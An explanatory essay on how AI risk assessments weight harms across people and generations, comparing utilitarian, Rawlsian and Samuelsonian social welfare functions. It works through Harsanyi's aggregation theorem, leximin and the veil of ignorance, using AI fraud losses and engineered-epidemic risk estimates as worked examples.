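# How to weight harms across groups and future people in AI risk assessment: utilitarian, Samuelsonian and Rawlsian rules

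## What an AI risk assessment decides when it adds up harms

An AI risk assessment estimates how much harm an AI system could cause and how likely that harm is. Companies and governments use these assessments to decide which dangers to deal with first. The harms nearly always fall on different people, so the assessor also has to decide how much a harm to one person counts against a harm to another. Welfare economics, which ranks policies by how people fare under them, has three well-known rules for this. The utilitarian rule adds up everyone's well-being and gives each unit the same weight. The Rawlsian rule ranks outcomes by the well-being of the worst-off person. It is named after the philosopher John Rawls but is much narrower than his theory of justice. The Samuelsonian rule, named after the economist Paul Samuelson, bases the weights on value judgements, which the assessor must state.

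### Fraud every year, or an epidemic that may never come

Suppose a government can afford to reduce only one of two AI risks, fraud or a man-made epidemic. Fraud is already happening. The FBI counted 22,364 complaints about AI-related scams in 2025, with losses of $893 million, or about $40,000 a complaint, according to KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026). The bureau warned that its count could be too low, according to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*. Older people lose the most to internet crime in general. They reported losses of $7.7 billion in 2025, compared with $4.6 billion for people in their thirties and forties, according to AARP, the American association for older people.

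The figures for the epidemic are forecasts. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, modelled lone attackers who engineer a virus. If AI systems could coach many more science graduates through the laboratory work and help them plan an attack, the model estimates that the yearly chance of such an epidemic would rise from 0.15% to 1.0% without further safeguards. An epidemic that took off might kill 2.5 million people. Expected deaths, the average over all the ways a year could turn out, would rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. (The model is a simulation over wide ranges, so its central figures do not multiply out exactly.) The 90% range for the higher figure is 1,200 to 305,000 deaths, and the experts and forecasters who reviewed the model put that figure at 8,000. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* surveyed 46 specialists and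 22 generalist forecasters about a broader event, any human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths. The median specialist put its yearly chance at 0.3%, and at 1.5% if language models gained certain capabilities.

Better estimates would help the government compare the two risks, but they would not be enough. Even if everyone accepted the figures as exact, someone would still have to decide how many emptied savings accounts are as bad as one death, and whether 2.5 million deaths in a single year are worse than the same number spread over two centuries.

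Analysts can compare deaths with financial losses by valuing both in money. Righetti values the 12,000 additional deaths at about $100 billion a year, more than a hundred times the reported losses to AI fraud. This comparison assumes a value of roughly $8 million per death and treats every dollar as equal, whoever loses it. Traditional cost-benefit analysis also treats dollars equally, because it ranks policies by the unweighted sum of what gains and losses are worth to people in money, as *Social welfare functions and health policy* explains. A pensioner who loses the $40,000 she lives on then counts exactly as much as an investor who barely notices losing the same amount. Analysts can correct for this by multiplying each person's money by a distributional weight, but they then have to choose the weights. Righetti does not claim to have made that choice, and writes that deaths on this scale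 must still be "triaged against" other public health priorities.

### From severity to a social welfare function

Engineers define risk as the likelihood of a harmful event combined with the severity of its consequences. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) applies this approach, used in nuclear power and aerospace, to AI. Because there is little historical data on novel AI failures, assessors place likelihood and severity in broad bands, such as orders of magnitude, and a workbook tool combines the results into a report card.

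Rating the severity of an event that harms several people involves weighting those harms. If an event would injure one person badly and a thousand people slightly, whoever gives it a single severity rating has traded the one person off against the thousand, perhaps without noticing.

Well-being is how good a person's life is for that person, and harm is a loss of it. Economists usually call well-being "utility", a word Broome considers ambiguous in *Lessons from economics*. A social welfare function is a formula that turns everyone's well-being into one number, and an assessor who adopts one ranks outcomes by that number. Its general form is W(u₁, u₂, …, uₙ), where u₁ is the first person's well-being, u₂ the second's, and so on.

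An invented example shows how much the choice of formula matters. A regulator can let an AI service launch at once (Policy A) or require safeguards first (Policy B). Policy A would make Chloe much better off but expose Ana to scams, and Ben's life would be the same under both policies. The first three rows give each person's well-being under each policy.

| | Policy A: launch at once | Policy B: safeguards first | Comes first |
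|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 | 4 | |
| Ben | 9 | 9 | |
| Chloe | 25 | 9 | |
| Sum (utilitarian) | 35 | 22 | A |
| Minimum (Rawlsian) | 1 | 4 | B |
| Sum of square roots (one Samuelsonian choice) | 9 | 8 | A |
| Product (another Samuelsonian choice) | 225 | 324 | B |

Under the utilitarian rule, Policy A is better because Chloe gains 16 points from an immediate launch, which is more than the 3 points Ana loses. Under the Rawlsian rule, Policy B is better because Ana is the single worst-off person under either policy, and she has 4 points with Policy B's safeguards but only 1 under Policy A.

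The sum and the minimum are each a single formula, but the Samuelsonian rule allows any function that rises with each person's well-being, provided the assessor states the value judgements behind its shape. The assessor must therefore choose a function before applying the rule to the table. Square roots and the product both give extra weight to the badly off, but they give different results here. The product ranks outcomes in the same order as the geometric mean, which is known as Nash social welfare. *Welfare as a Guiding Principle for Machine Learning* (2025) presents Nash social welfare, the sum and the minimum as possible goals for machine learning. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), a paper on AI and existential risk, treats the utilitarian and Rawlsian functions as extreme cases of one general function, with a parameter for how strongly inequality counts against an outcome.

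All four scores depend only on where people end up. An assessor who counts only harms, not benefits, also needs a default against which to measure losses. *Quantifying Harm* (2022) gives the example of a surgeon who could take Billy's organs to save several patients. If the default is that everybody stays in their current state of health, taking the organs harms Billy and leaving him alone harms no one, so the second option minimises harm. In the table, if Policy B is the default, an immediate launch harms Ana by 3 points and the safeguards harm nobody. If Policy A is the default, the safeguards harm Chloe by 16 points and the launch harms nobody. Minimising harm therefore means choosing whichever policy the assessor took as the default. A register of AI harms without a column for benefits has this problem, and its compilers should at least state which default they used.

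Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom*, note that social welfare functions appeal to AI developers, who already train systems to maximise a function, but give two reasons for caution. The functions in common use depend only on consequences, so they may leave out duties and other moral considerations that a society cares about. They also require a complete ranking of all the options, but people may agree that one option is better than two others without ever agreeing on how to rank those two.

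### Comparing one person with another

Every score in the table rests on the assumption that a 9 for Ben means the same as a 9 for Chloe. This is an interpersonal comparison, and such comparisons can be stronger or weaker. In *Social welfare functionals and interpersonal comparability*, d’Aspremont and Gevers treat assumptions about these comparisons as limits on the information a rule may use.

The Rawlsian rule requires an assessor to compare only levels, for example to judge that Ana is worse off than Chloe. The utilitarian rule requires the assessor to compare only gains and losses, for example to judge that Chloe gains more from the launch than Ana loses, without needing to know which of them has the better life. If Ana's life turns out to be 30 points better under both policies than the assessor thought, the sum still puts Policy A ahead by 13 points, but the minimum is now 9 under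 either policy and no longer separates them. An assessor who wants gains to count for more when they go to people who are worse off must compare both levels and changes.

Assessors who refuse to compare one person's welfare with another's have very little basis for ranking options for a group. Korinek and Balwit recall Kenneth Arrow's proof that, under a few modest conditions, no method can turn individual rankings of the options into a consistent social ranking in every case unless one person dictates the outcome. Researchers often make such comparisons without saying so. For example, anyone who averages answers to a life-satisfaction question assumes that a step from 3 to 4 is worth as much to one respondent as to another, and few defend that assumption.

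The Pareto principle avoids the difficulty of comparing people. Under this principle, an option is better overall if it is better for someone and worse for no one. (The plain minimum does not fully satisfy the principle, since raising Ben from 9 to 12 under Policy B leaves the score at 4.) But the principle cannot rank options when some people gain and others lose. It therefore does not rank the two policies in the table, and it will rarely rank two AI risks when protecting one set of people leaves another exposed.

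Anonymity requires that a policy's scores stay the same when people swap levels of well-being. If Ana had the 25 and Chloe the 1, Policy A would keep all four of its scores. This requirement is attractive because it rules out favouritism, but it also makes the ranking ignore group membership. *Quantifying Harm* gives the example of a policy that requires certain people to work during a pandemic, which may harm one gender or ethnicity more than others. It assumes that the modeller lists the protected groups in advance, but under an anonymous rule that list doesn't affect the ranking. An assessor who thinks it should matter that the same group keeps bearing the harm has to either give up anonymity among individuals or enter whole groups into the formula instead of individuals.

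### Judging before or after the coin lands

The table left out chance, which every risk assessment has to include. Suppose a coin toss will decide which of two people suffers a grave harm. An assessor can judge the situation ex ante by comparing the two people's prospects before the toss, which are equal because each faces a 50% chance of harm. An assessor can also judge it ex post by scoring each possible outcome, in which one person is harmed and the other is spared, and then averaging the scores.

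Suppose the coin toss leaves the victim with a well-being of 0 and the other person with 10, while the alternative gives both a certain 4. The utilitarian rule prefers the toss, by 10 to 8, whether it is applied before the toss (ex ante) or after it (ex post). Under the Rawlsian rule, the timing reverses the ranking. Ex ante, each person can expect 5, which beats 4, so the toss wins. Ex post, one person has 0 however the coin lands, so the toss averages 0 and the certain option wins. *Social evaluation under risk and uncertainty* (2018) traces the theory of such cases to two papers that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1953 and 1955, when most work in the field still ranked outcomes as if they were certain.

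The epidemic is a toss of this kind on a much larger scale. If the 14,000 expected deaths were spread evenly across the world's eight billion people, each person would face a yearly chance of death below 1 in 500,000. But by the end of the year, either no such epidemic will have occurred or one that could kill 2.5 million people will have.

### Likelihood and blame are separate questions

People who seem to disagree about how to weight harms often disagree about facts, such as whether the yearly chance of an engineered epidemic is 0.6% or 1.0%, which no social welfare function can settle. *Quantifying Harm* discusses probability weighting, in which the analyst replaces the actual probability of a harm with a number closer to how people respond to risk, and applies it to cases such as the small risk of death in everyday driving. This puts a value judgement in the likelihood column, and readers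 will probably mistake it for an estimate unless the unadjusted probability appears beside it.

Responsibility for a harm does not change its size. A pensioner who loses $40,000 to a voice-cloning scam has lost the same amount however the blame is divided among the scammer, the developer whose model cloned the voice and the bank that let the payment through. Blame bears on who should pay and whom to regulate. Some assessors may want to give less weight to harms that people knowingly risked. That position is coherent, but it is another value judgement about the weights, and they have to argue for it as one.

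*Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence* (Baum, 2020) similarly separates three decisions that designers must make when an AI system is meant to follow society's ethical views: whose views count, how to find out those views and how to combine them. The designers cannot leave these decisions to the system, because any procedure for making them has to start from some answer. A risk assessor faces the same decisions about well-being, and the utilitarian, Rawlsian and Samuelsonian rules deal only with how to combine it. Deciding whose well-being counts can matter more than choosing among the rules. As Baum stresses, future generations could vastly outnumber the people alive now. They get no weight under any of these rules unless the assessor first includes them.

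## The utilitarian rule: equal weight for every unit of well-being

The utilitarian rule ranks outcomes by adding up everyone's well-being:

W = u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ

If the outcome is uncertain, the assessor averages this sum over the possible outcomes, weighting each by its probability. Spears and Zuber (2022), in *Foundations of utilitarianism under risk and variable population*, call utilitarianism the most prominent social welfare function in economics.

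Under this formula, the badness of a harm is proportional to the number of people harmed, the well-being each loses and the probability of the loss. Taking 10 points of well-being from each of two people is twice as bad as taking 10 points from one, and taking 5 points from each of two people is as bad as taking 10 from one. A 1% chance of losing 10 points is as bad as a certain loss of 0.1. It makes no difference who bears the harm, how well off they were before it or whether they also bore the previous one.

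### Losses of money and losses of well-being

An extra dollar usually does more for a poor person than for a rich one, which economists call diminishing marginal utility. Because the utilitarian rule adds up well-being rather than dollars, it usually counts the same financial loss as a greater harm when a poor person bears it, without giving the poor any special weight.

Suppose that each doubling of a person's wealth adds 10 points to her well-being. A pensioner with $80,000 who loses $40,000 to a voice-cloning scam loses half her wealth, which lowers her well-being by 10 points. An investor with $4 million who loses the same amount loses 1% of her wealth, which lowers her well-being by about 0.145 points. The pensioner's loss of well-being is about 69 times as large. The utilitarian rule therefore gives protecting her priority over protecting 68 such investors, whereas adding up dollar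 losses would favor the investors, who would lose $2.72 million between them.

This advantage disappears when the losses are already measured in well-being. If the pensioner's well-being is 30, the investor's is about 86 on the same scale. Suppose an illness would lower the pensioner's well-being by 10 points and the investor's by 11, and the government can protect only one of them. Under the utilitarian rule, it protects the investor, even though she would still have about 75 points after falling ill. An assessor who finds this wrong may prefer a prioritarian rule, which also adds up well-being but gives more weight to gains for people who are worse off.

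The advantage also depends on people getting similar benefits from money. If chronic pain makes a man's life bad and makes extra money less useful to him, the utilitarian rule favors giving the money to someone healthier.

These calculations compare two people's losses on one scale. Ng acknowledges in *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* that many modern economists reject such comparisons, but argues that questions about distribution need them. He draws on the economist Francis Edgeworth's idea of a just perceivable increment of happiness, the smallest improvement a person can notice.

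### Harsanyi's aggregation theorem

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk point out in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* that John Stuart Mill, Henry Sidgwick and Richard Hare all argued for utilitarianism but took for granted that well-being should be added up, rather than multiplied or judged by its minimum. Harsanyi gave an argument for adding it up in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955). By then, critics had persuaded many economists to give up the simple sum, and Abram Bergson had proposed replacing it with a function of any form, chosen according to one's own value judgements. Harsanyi showed that a few conditions on choices under risk leave much less freedom in choosing the function.

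His theorem is about lotteries, meaning options whose outcomes have known probabilities. A person follows expected utility if we can assign each outcome a number, called its utility, such that she always prefers the lottery with the higher probability-weighted average utility. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern worked out which preferences fit this pattern. Their main condition, independence, is that adding the same chance of the same third outcome to two lotteries never reverses a preference between them.

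The theorem has three premises:

- Individual expected utility: each person ranks lotteries by expected utility.
- Social expected utility: the ranking for society as a whole also follows expected utility.
- Pareto indifference: if everyone is indifferent between two lotteries, society is indifferent too.

From these premises it follows that society's score for any lottery is a weighted sum of people's utilities:

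W = a₁U₁ + a₂U₂ + … + aₙUₙ + b

U is the utility derived from a person's choices among lotteries, and it may or may not be the same as well-being, u. The constant b does not affect the ranking.

A small case shows why the scores have to add up. Suppose society has already scored three of these four outcomes.

| Outcome | Ana's utility | Ben's utility | Society's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither gains | 0 | 0 | 0 |
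| Only Ana gains | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Only Ben gains | 0 | 10 | 20 |
| Both gain | 10 | 10 | ? |

A coin toss between "only Ana gains" and "only Ben gains" gives each person an expected utility of 5. Society scores this toss at 15, halfway between 10 and 20. A toss between "both gain" and "neither gains" also gives each person 5, so Ana and Ben are indifferent between the two tosses. By Pareto indifference, society must be indifferent too, so it must also score the second toss at 15. "Both gain" therefore has to score 30, which is 10 plus 20. Society cannot add a bonus when both people gain or subtract a penalty when only one does.

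The same reasoning applies to gains of other sizes. If Ana gets 5 for certain and Ben gets 0, both are indifferent between this outcome and a coin toss between "only Ana gains" and "neither gains". Society must therefore score the outcome at 5, half the score of Ana's full gain. Repeating the argument with other probabilities and more people gives the general formula.

### Making the weights equal

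In the table, each point of Ben's utility counts twice as much as a point of Ana's, which is consistent with all the premises. An assessor could also satisfy them while giving her own country's citizens ten times the weight of foreigners. Pareto indifference allows even negative weights. The theorem needs the full Pareto principle to guarantee positive weights.

A utility scale has no natural unit, so we can choose one, just as we can measure temperature in Celsius or Fahrenheit. Doubling all of Ben's numbers would make both weights equal to 1, and Harsanyi later proposed choosing people's scales in this way. But this only relabels Ben's utility. In *Social evaluation under risk and uncertainty*, Philippe Mongin and Marcus Pivato object that no assumption of the theorem justifies the step. *Utilitarian Social Choice and Distributional Welfare Analysis* (2024) likewise argues that a version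 of the theorem for very large populations cannot guarantee equal weights unless the size of a utility number is meaningful.

Equal weights therefore need two more steps. The assessor has to put everyone's utility on a common scale, so that one unit is worth as much to Ben as to Ana, and then require anonymity on that scale. Both steps are judgements about people that choices among lotteries do not settle.

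Harsanyi had made a different argument in 1953, using an imagined observer with an equal chance of being anyone in society. If this observer maximizes expected utility, she will choose the option with the highest average utility, so each of n people gets a weight of 1/n. The argument still needs a common scale for people's utilities, because changing the unit of one person's utility can offset a change in that person's weight. Rawls rejected Harsanyi's reasoning and argued for giving priority to the worst-off instead.

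### Do the premises hold?

People do not always follow expected utility. In an example by the economist Maurice Allais, many people would take $1 million for certain over a gamble with a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Many of them would also take a 10% chance of $5 million over an 11% chance of $1 million. The second choice is the first with an 89% chance of $1 million removed from both options, so switching to the riskier option violates independence. Defenders of the theorem can reply that the premise describes how people would choose if they were fully rational, but an assessor who accepts this reply is no longer using people's actual attitudes to risk.

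People who care about equality have a reason to reject Pareto indifference, even though it looks almost too weak to dispute. Suppose one coin toss will leave Ana and Ben either both with 1 unit of well-being or both with 0, and another will give 1 to one of them and 0 to the other. Each person has the same 50% chance of getting 1 under both tosses, so both are indifferent, and Pareto indifference requires society to be indifferent too. An egalitarian may still prefer the first toss, because it is certain to leave Ana and Ben equal.

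Caring about equality in this way can also mean choosing an option that everyone expects to be worse. In Mongin and Pivato's example, one coin toss decides which of two people gets 9 and which gets 81, while another decides who gets 25 and who gets 64. Each person expects 45 from the first toss and 44.5 from the second, so both prefer the first. But an assessor who scores outcomes by the sum of square roots, as in one row of the earlier table of policies, would choose the second, which scores 13 against 12 for the first.

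Pareto reasoning has a different problem when people disagree about probabilities. Suppose two countries are deciding whether to race to build a powerful AI system. The winner would gain 10 and the loser would lose 20. If each country is 90% sure of winning, each expects to gain 7, so both want to race. But whoever wins, the two countries together lose 10. They agree only because they hold beliefs that cannot both be right, which Mongin called spurious unanimity. He also proved that if two people have different values and each uses their own probabilities, the premises are consistent only if their beliefs are identical.

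Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler proposed applying the Pareto principle only where everyone agrees on the probabilities. This restores a weighted sum of people's utilities for outcomes. It also makes society's probabilities an average of theirs, and that average can be badly wrong. Suppose three explanations of an AI failure have probabilities of 49%, 2% and 49%. One expert learns that the third is false, and another learns that the first is false. Each now gives the second explanation a probability of about 4%, and so does their average. But their combined evidence rules out the first and third explanations, so the second must be true. An assessor does better to pool the experts' evidence and use one set of probabilities for everyone.

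The theorem is still useful when the Pareto principle holds only approximately. *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (2025) proves that if a decision-maker departs only slightly from the principle, their ranking stays close to a weighted sum.

### Diamond's lottery and fair chances

The economist Peter Diamond argued against the premise that society should follow expected utility. Suppose there is one dose of a drug and two patients, Ana and Ben. Whoever gets the dose has a utility of 1, and the other has 0.

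| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Toss a coin for the dose | Ana 1, Ben 0 | Ana 0, Ben 1 |
| Give the dose to Ana | Ana 1, Ben 0 | Ana 1, Ben 0 |

Total utility is 1 in every cell, so the utilitarian rule ranks the two options equally. Diamond thought the coin toss was better because it gives Ben "a fair shake". But if it is equally good for Ana or Ben to get the dose, the coin toss cannot have higher expected utility than giving the dose to either of them outright, because its expected utility is the average of two equal values.

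Harsanyi answered that society should meet ordinary standards of rationality. Amartya Sen replied that this begs the question, since the example is about what those standards should be. Harsanyi's better answer was that the "great lottery of life" had already decided who would be Ana and who would be Ben, so a second toss added nothing. This will not persuade anyone who thinks a lottery over who you are differs from a lottery over what happens to you, and later theorists have worked out rules that treat the two differently.

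Diamond's view requires giving up more than expected utility. Statewise dominance, a much weaker principle, implies that two options are equally good if their outcomes are equally good however the coin lands. Diamond's two options meet this condition if it doesn't matter which patient gets the dose. To prefer the toss, he must reject statewise dominance or deny that the outcomes are equally good.

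It may be more promising to deny that the outcomes are equally good. Losing a fair toss is arguably better for Ben than being passed over without a chance. If the assessor counts unfair treatment as a harm to Ben, his utility is lower when Ana gets the dose without a toss, so the toss ranks higher under the utilitarian rule. This reply keeps all the premises but weakens the theorem, because an assessor could recast almost any objection to summing utilities as another harm.

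### Whether utility measures well-being

Someone can accept every premise and still doubt that the theorem supports the utilitarian rule. Sen, and later the economist John Weymark, pointed out that the theorem adds up utilities that represent choices among lotteries, which may differ from the well-being that the utilitarian rule adds up.

Suppose Ben is indifferent between a well-being of 25 for certain and a coin toss between 0 and 100. In expected utility theory, his utility at 25 is then halfway between his utilities at 0 and 100. The square root of well-being fits this choice, since it gives utilities of 0, 5 and 10 at well-being levels of 0, 25 and 100. If Ana has the same attitude to risk, total utility is 10 whether both of them get 25 or one gets 100 and the other 0. By the theorem, these outcomes are equally good, even though total well-being is 50 in the first and 100 in the second.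 Summing utilities therefore gives extra weight to the well-being of the worse off, as a prioritarian rule does.

One reply is that well-being can be measured only through people's choices under risk. On this view, Ben's life at 25 is halfway between his lives at 0 and 100, and the number 25 was misleading. This is hard to accept if we think a cautious person and a bold person can gain equally from the same improvement.

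Mongin and Pivato take a middle position. They argue that the objection shows only that the premises do not prove that utility measures well-being, and that further assumptions could complete the proof. Part of the theorem, they add, survives without those assumptions. Even if utility has to be transformed before it measures anything that matters, society still ranks outcomes by a sum with one term for each person. A trade-off between Ana and Ben therefore does not depend on how well off Chloe is, provided the choice does not affect her. Ranking outcomes by the minimum lacks this property, because Ana's and Ben's gains make no difference to the minimum if Chloe remains the worst-off.

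### A proof from dominance

Gustafsson, Spears and Zuber (2023), in *Expectational Total Utilitarianism Is Implied by Social and Individual Dominance*, derive a similar sum without assuming that individuals or society follow expected utility. They assume statewise dominance for society and stochastic dominance for individuals. Stochastic dominance compares a person's chances of reaching each level of well-being. One prospect dominates another if it gives at least as high a chance of reaching every level and a higher chance of reaching some level. Under this assumption, a change that improves someone's prospect in this sense and leaves everyone else's at least as good is an improvement overall, and two options are equally good if everyone's chances are the same under both.

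The argument first shows that the well-being of people unaffected by a choice cannot change which option is better. Suppose society preferred policy X to policy Y for Ana and Ben when Chloe was rich, but preferred Y to X when Chloe was poor. Now suppose a coin decides whether Chloe is rich (heads) or poor (tails). The first plan uses X on heads and Y on tails, and the second does the reverse. The first plan is better however the coin lands, so by statewise dominance it is better overall. But Ana and Ben have a 50% chance of each policy under both plans, and Chloe has the same 50% chance of being rich, so the plans must also be equally good. This is a contradiction, so society's preference between X and Y cannot depend on Chloe's wealth in this way.

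With some technical conditions, this result makes society's score a sum within each outcome. The next step extends the sum across outcomes. Suppose a fair coin is tossed. On heads, Ana gets 1 point and Ben gets 2, and on tails, Ana gets 3 and Ben gets 4. If we use a plain sum for simplicity, it is equally good for Ana to get all 3 points on heads and Ben to get all 7 on tails. Moving Ben's 7 points from tails to heads doesn't change his chances, so the result is still equally good. All 10 points now fall on heads, so the score depends only on their total.

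The theorem also requires a condition called compensation, under which a large enough change in one person's well-being can offset any gains or losses to everyone else. A second theorem, for populations whose size can vary, does not require this condition and supports using total rather than average well-being.

Gustafsson and colleagues derive a more general rule than the utilitarian one. It is a sum of transformed well-being, and if everyone counts impartially, the transformation is the same for each person. The rule is utilitarian if the transformation is a straight line and prioritarian if it flattens out as well-being rises.

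The proof addresses the objection that people violate expected utility, but not the egalitarian objection. An egalitarian who cares whether Ana and Ben end up equal denies that two options are equally good whenever each person has the same chances under both. Gustafsson and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption of their fixed-population theorem is controversial.

### What an assessor has to reject

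Some people have tried to settle the argument with Harsanyi's theorem. *Harsanyi’s Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV*, an online post about how an AI should combine people's preferences, concludes that any alternative to a weighted sum risks a choice bad for everyone. A commenter replied that the right response to someone who dislikes the conclusion is "tell me which of my premises you dislike." The commenter also noticed an unstated premise, that the set of people and their preferences is fixed. Many AI risks would change who is born, so an assessor cannot assume this.

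The theorem is most useful to a risk assessor for identifying which assumption her views require her to give up. If she values fair chances for their own sake, she has to reject social expected utility, unless she counts unfairness as a harm. If she gives citizens of some countries more weight than citizens of others, she can keep all three premises but has to give up anonymity. If she thinks 2.5 million deaths in one epidemic are worse than the same expected number spread over many years, even when each person's prospects are identical in both cases, she has to reject Pareto indifference.

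Applying the Rawlsian rule ex post also conflicts with Pareto. In the earlier coin-toss example, the rule gives each person the certain 4, although both would prefer the toss if they ranked lotteries by expected well-being.

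## The Rawlsian rule: the worst-off come first

As a formula, the Rawlsian rule is:

W = min(u₁, u₂, …, uₙ)

Economists call this maximin over persons, because the best outcome is the one that maximizes the minimum.

In the earlier example of the illness, the utilitarian rule favored protecting the investor, who would lose 11 points, while the pensioner would lose 10. The Rawlsian rule gives priority to whoever would otherwise end up worst off. It favors the pensioner, who would fall from 30 to 20, while the investor would still have about 75. It would favor the pensioner even if the investor stood to lose 60 points and fall to 26. But if the investor stood to lose 70 points, she would end up at 16, and under this rule the government should protect her instead.

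### Maximin and leximin

Maximin ignores any harm that leaves the lowest position unchanged. Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe have well-being of 2, 9 and 9, and a scam would lower Ben to 4 without affecting Ana or Chloe. The minimum is 2 with or without the scam, so maximin gives no reason to prevent it. In practice, AI fraud would probably not change the situation of the worst-off person among eight billion, so maximin would give nearly every policy on fraud the same score.

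Leximin, which Amartya Sen introduced in 1970, solves this problem by breaking ties. The assessor lines people up from worst-off to best-off under each option, then compares the two lines place by place until they differ. Without the scam the line is 2, 9, 9, and with it the line is 2, 4, 9. The worst-off person is at 2 either way, but the second worst-off is at 9 without the scam and only 4 with it, so leximin favors preventing the scam. If outcomes are certain, leximin also satisfies the Pareto principle.

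Both rules give the worst-off absolute priority. If everyone has 3 points in one outcome, while in another a single person has 2 and a million others have 100, leximin ranks the first outcome higher because the single person's gain of 1 point outweighs the others' loss of 97 points each.

Leximin has a practical advantage when measurements are crude. Suppose one option gives two people 0 and 16, and another gives them 4 and 9. The first option has the larger sum, 16 to 13. If the assessor had recorded the square roots of these numbers, the second would have the larger sum, 5 to 4. Leximin ranks the second option higher on both scales, because it uses only the order of the levels. This matters to assessors who rate severity in broad bands, because they rarely know how much worse one band is than the next. Among rankings that satisfy anonymity, leximin is the only one that satisfies the Pareto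 principle, stays the same under every rescaling that preserves the order of levels, and always counts it as an improvement to narrow the gap between two people by moving well-being from the better off to the worse off.

### Rawls's own principle

Rawls proposed two principles of justice, which *Reconstructing AI Ethics Principles* quotes, not a formula for ranking risks. One gives everyone the same basic liberties. The other permits social and economic inequalities only if everyone has a fair opportunity to reach the better positions and the inequalities are "to the greatest benefit of the least advantaged." This last requirement is the difference principle.

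The difference principle applies to a society's basic institutions, such as its economic system, rather than to individual decisions. Rawls measured how well off people are by their primary goods, which include income, wealth and opportunities, and he compared representative members of social groups rather than single individuals. Basic liberties take priority over the principle, so no economic gain, even for the poorest, can justify taking them away. Rawls did not apply the principle to the question of how much to save for later generations.

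An assessor who looks only at the well-being of the worst-off person leaves out most of Rawls's theory. Suppose an AI surveillance system would cut crime in the poorest districts and raise the worst-off person's well-being from 4 to 6, but would also let the police read everyone's messages. The Rawlsian rule favors the system because the minimum rises. Rawls would first ask whether the system violates basic liberties, and if it did, the gain could not justify it. Measuring well-being instead of primary goods can also change who counts as worst off. A rich man with severe depression may have the lowest well-being in his country but more primary goods than almost anyone else there.

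Some AI systems may still fall under Rawls's theory. Gabriel, in *Toward a Theory of Justice for Artificial Intelligence*, argues that AI increasingly shapes how basic institutions work, so these systems should meet Rawlsian standards, with particular attention to the worst-off. This is easiest to accept for an algorithm that decides who receives state benefits. Private companies are a harder case, because some philosophers count only legally coercive institutions as part of the basic structure, while others look at how deeply an institution affects people's lives. On either view, Rawls meant the difference principle as a test for institutions, not as a way for an official to choose between working on fraud and working on epidemics.

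### The original position

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971, revised 1999), Rawls bases his principles on a thought experiment called the original position. People choose the principles for their society from behind a veil of ignorance, which hides their own class, talents and interests, so they can't tailor the rules to favor themselves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Original Position* compares this device to older accounts of the moral point of view, such as Adam Smith's impartial spectator.

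Rawls argued that each person in this position would cautiously choose the society whose worst-off members fare best, because she might turn out to be one of them. He defended this way of choosing only for situations in which people cannot assign probabilities to the outcomes, care little about gains above the minimum they can secure, and face alternatives with outcomes they could hardly accept. He designed the original position so that all three conditions hold. Someone who might turn out to be a slave, and who values her freedom far more than luxuries, has good reason not to gamble on a society with a higher average.

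Rawls also argued from what he called the strains of commitment, and this argument does not depend on any rule for choosing under uncertainty. The people behind the veil must make a lasting agreement in good faith. In a utilitarian society, those at the bottom may have to accept worse lives so that others can have better ones. A person who suspects she could not live with this arrangement cannot honestly agree to it in advance.

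### Harsanyi's reply

Harsanyi (1975), in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality*, accepted the veil of ignorance but rejected maximin as the rule for choosing behind it. He imagined someone in New York who can take a dull, badly paid job there or an excellent one in Chicago that requires a flight, which might crash. Suppose death scores 0, the New York job 40 and the Chicago job 100. If the chance of a crash is one in a million, the Chicago job has an expected score of 99.9999. Maximin still favors New York, however small the chance of a crash, because the worst outcome there is 40 and the worst outcome of choosing Chicago is 0. Harsanyi pointed out that someone who lived by this rule could never cross a street.

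Harsanyi thought a rational person behind the veil would instead assume she had an equal chance of being anyone and maximize her expected utility, as in his 1953 argument. Suppose that in one society 1% of people have a utility of 10 and the rest have 90, while in another everyone has 11. Harsanyi's chooser would take the first, because its average utility is 89.2. A chooser who follows maximin would take the second, because its worst-off people have 11 rather than 10.

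Rawls objected that people behind the veil have no evidence on which to base probabilities. Harsanyi answered that they cannot avoid using probabilities. Suppose someone offers you a choice between $100 if a candidate wins an election and $100 if the candidate loses. If you take the first bet, you act as though the candidate has at least an even chance. Similarly, a person who follows maximin behind the veil acts as though she were almost certain to be the worst-off person, and Harsanyi saw no justification for that.

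This is a good objection to maximin as a bet, but it does not establish that the chances should be equal. Harsanyi made them equal partly because he thought people should treat possibilities as equally likely when they know nothing that favors any of them, which Rawls accepted for anyone who uses probabilities at all. Harsanyi's other reason was that morality requires giving everyone's interests the same weight, which someone who thinks the worst-off have a special claim will reject. Moehler (2018), in *The Rawls-Harsanyi dispute*, argues that the disagreement was always moral. On this reading, Rawls's version of the veil expresses autonomy, reciprocity and impartiality, while Harsanyi's equal chances express impersonality. If Moehler is right, a risk assessor cannot use decision theory to choose between the two rules.

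A rule between the utilitarian and Rawlsian ones is also possible. In *Taking Risks behind the Veil of Ignorance*, Buchak starts from Harsanyi's framework but concludes that everyone's well-being counts, with more weight on people who are worse off relative to others.

### The doctor and the two patients

Harsanyi also attacked priority for the worst-off directly. In his example, a doctor has enough antibiotic to treat only one of two patients with pneumonia. One is otherwise healthy and would recover fully, while the other has terminal cancer and would gain a few months. Harsanyi argued that the difference principle would give the drug to the cancer patient, whereas common sense and utilitarianism would give it to the otherwise healthy one.

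Harsanyi's result in this example depends on how the doctor measures well-being. Suppose she counts only remaining years of life, and the drug would give the healthy patient 40 years and the cancer patient half a year. The patient who doesn't get the drug has 0 years either way, so maximin is indifferent and leximin gives the drug to the healthy patient. Harsanyi's result follows if she counts whole lives and the cancer patient's life is worse than the healthy patient's no matter who gets the drug.

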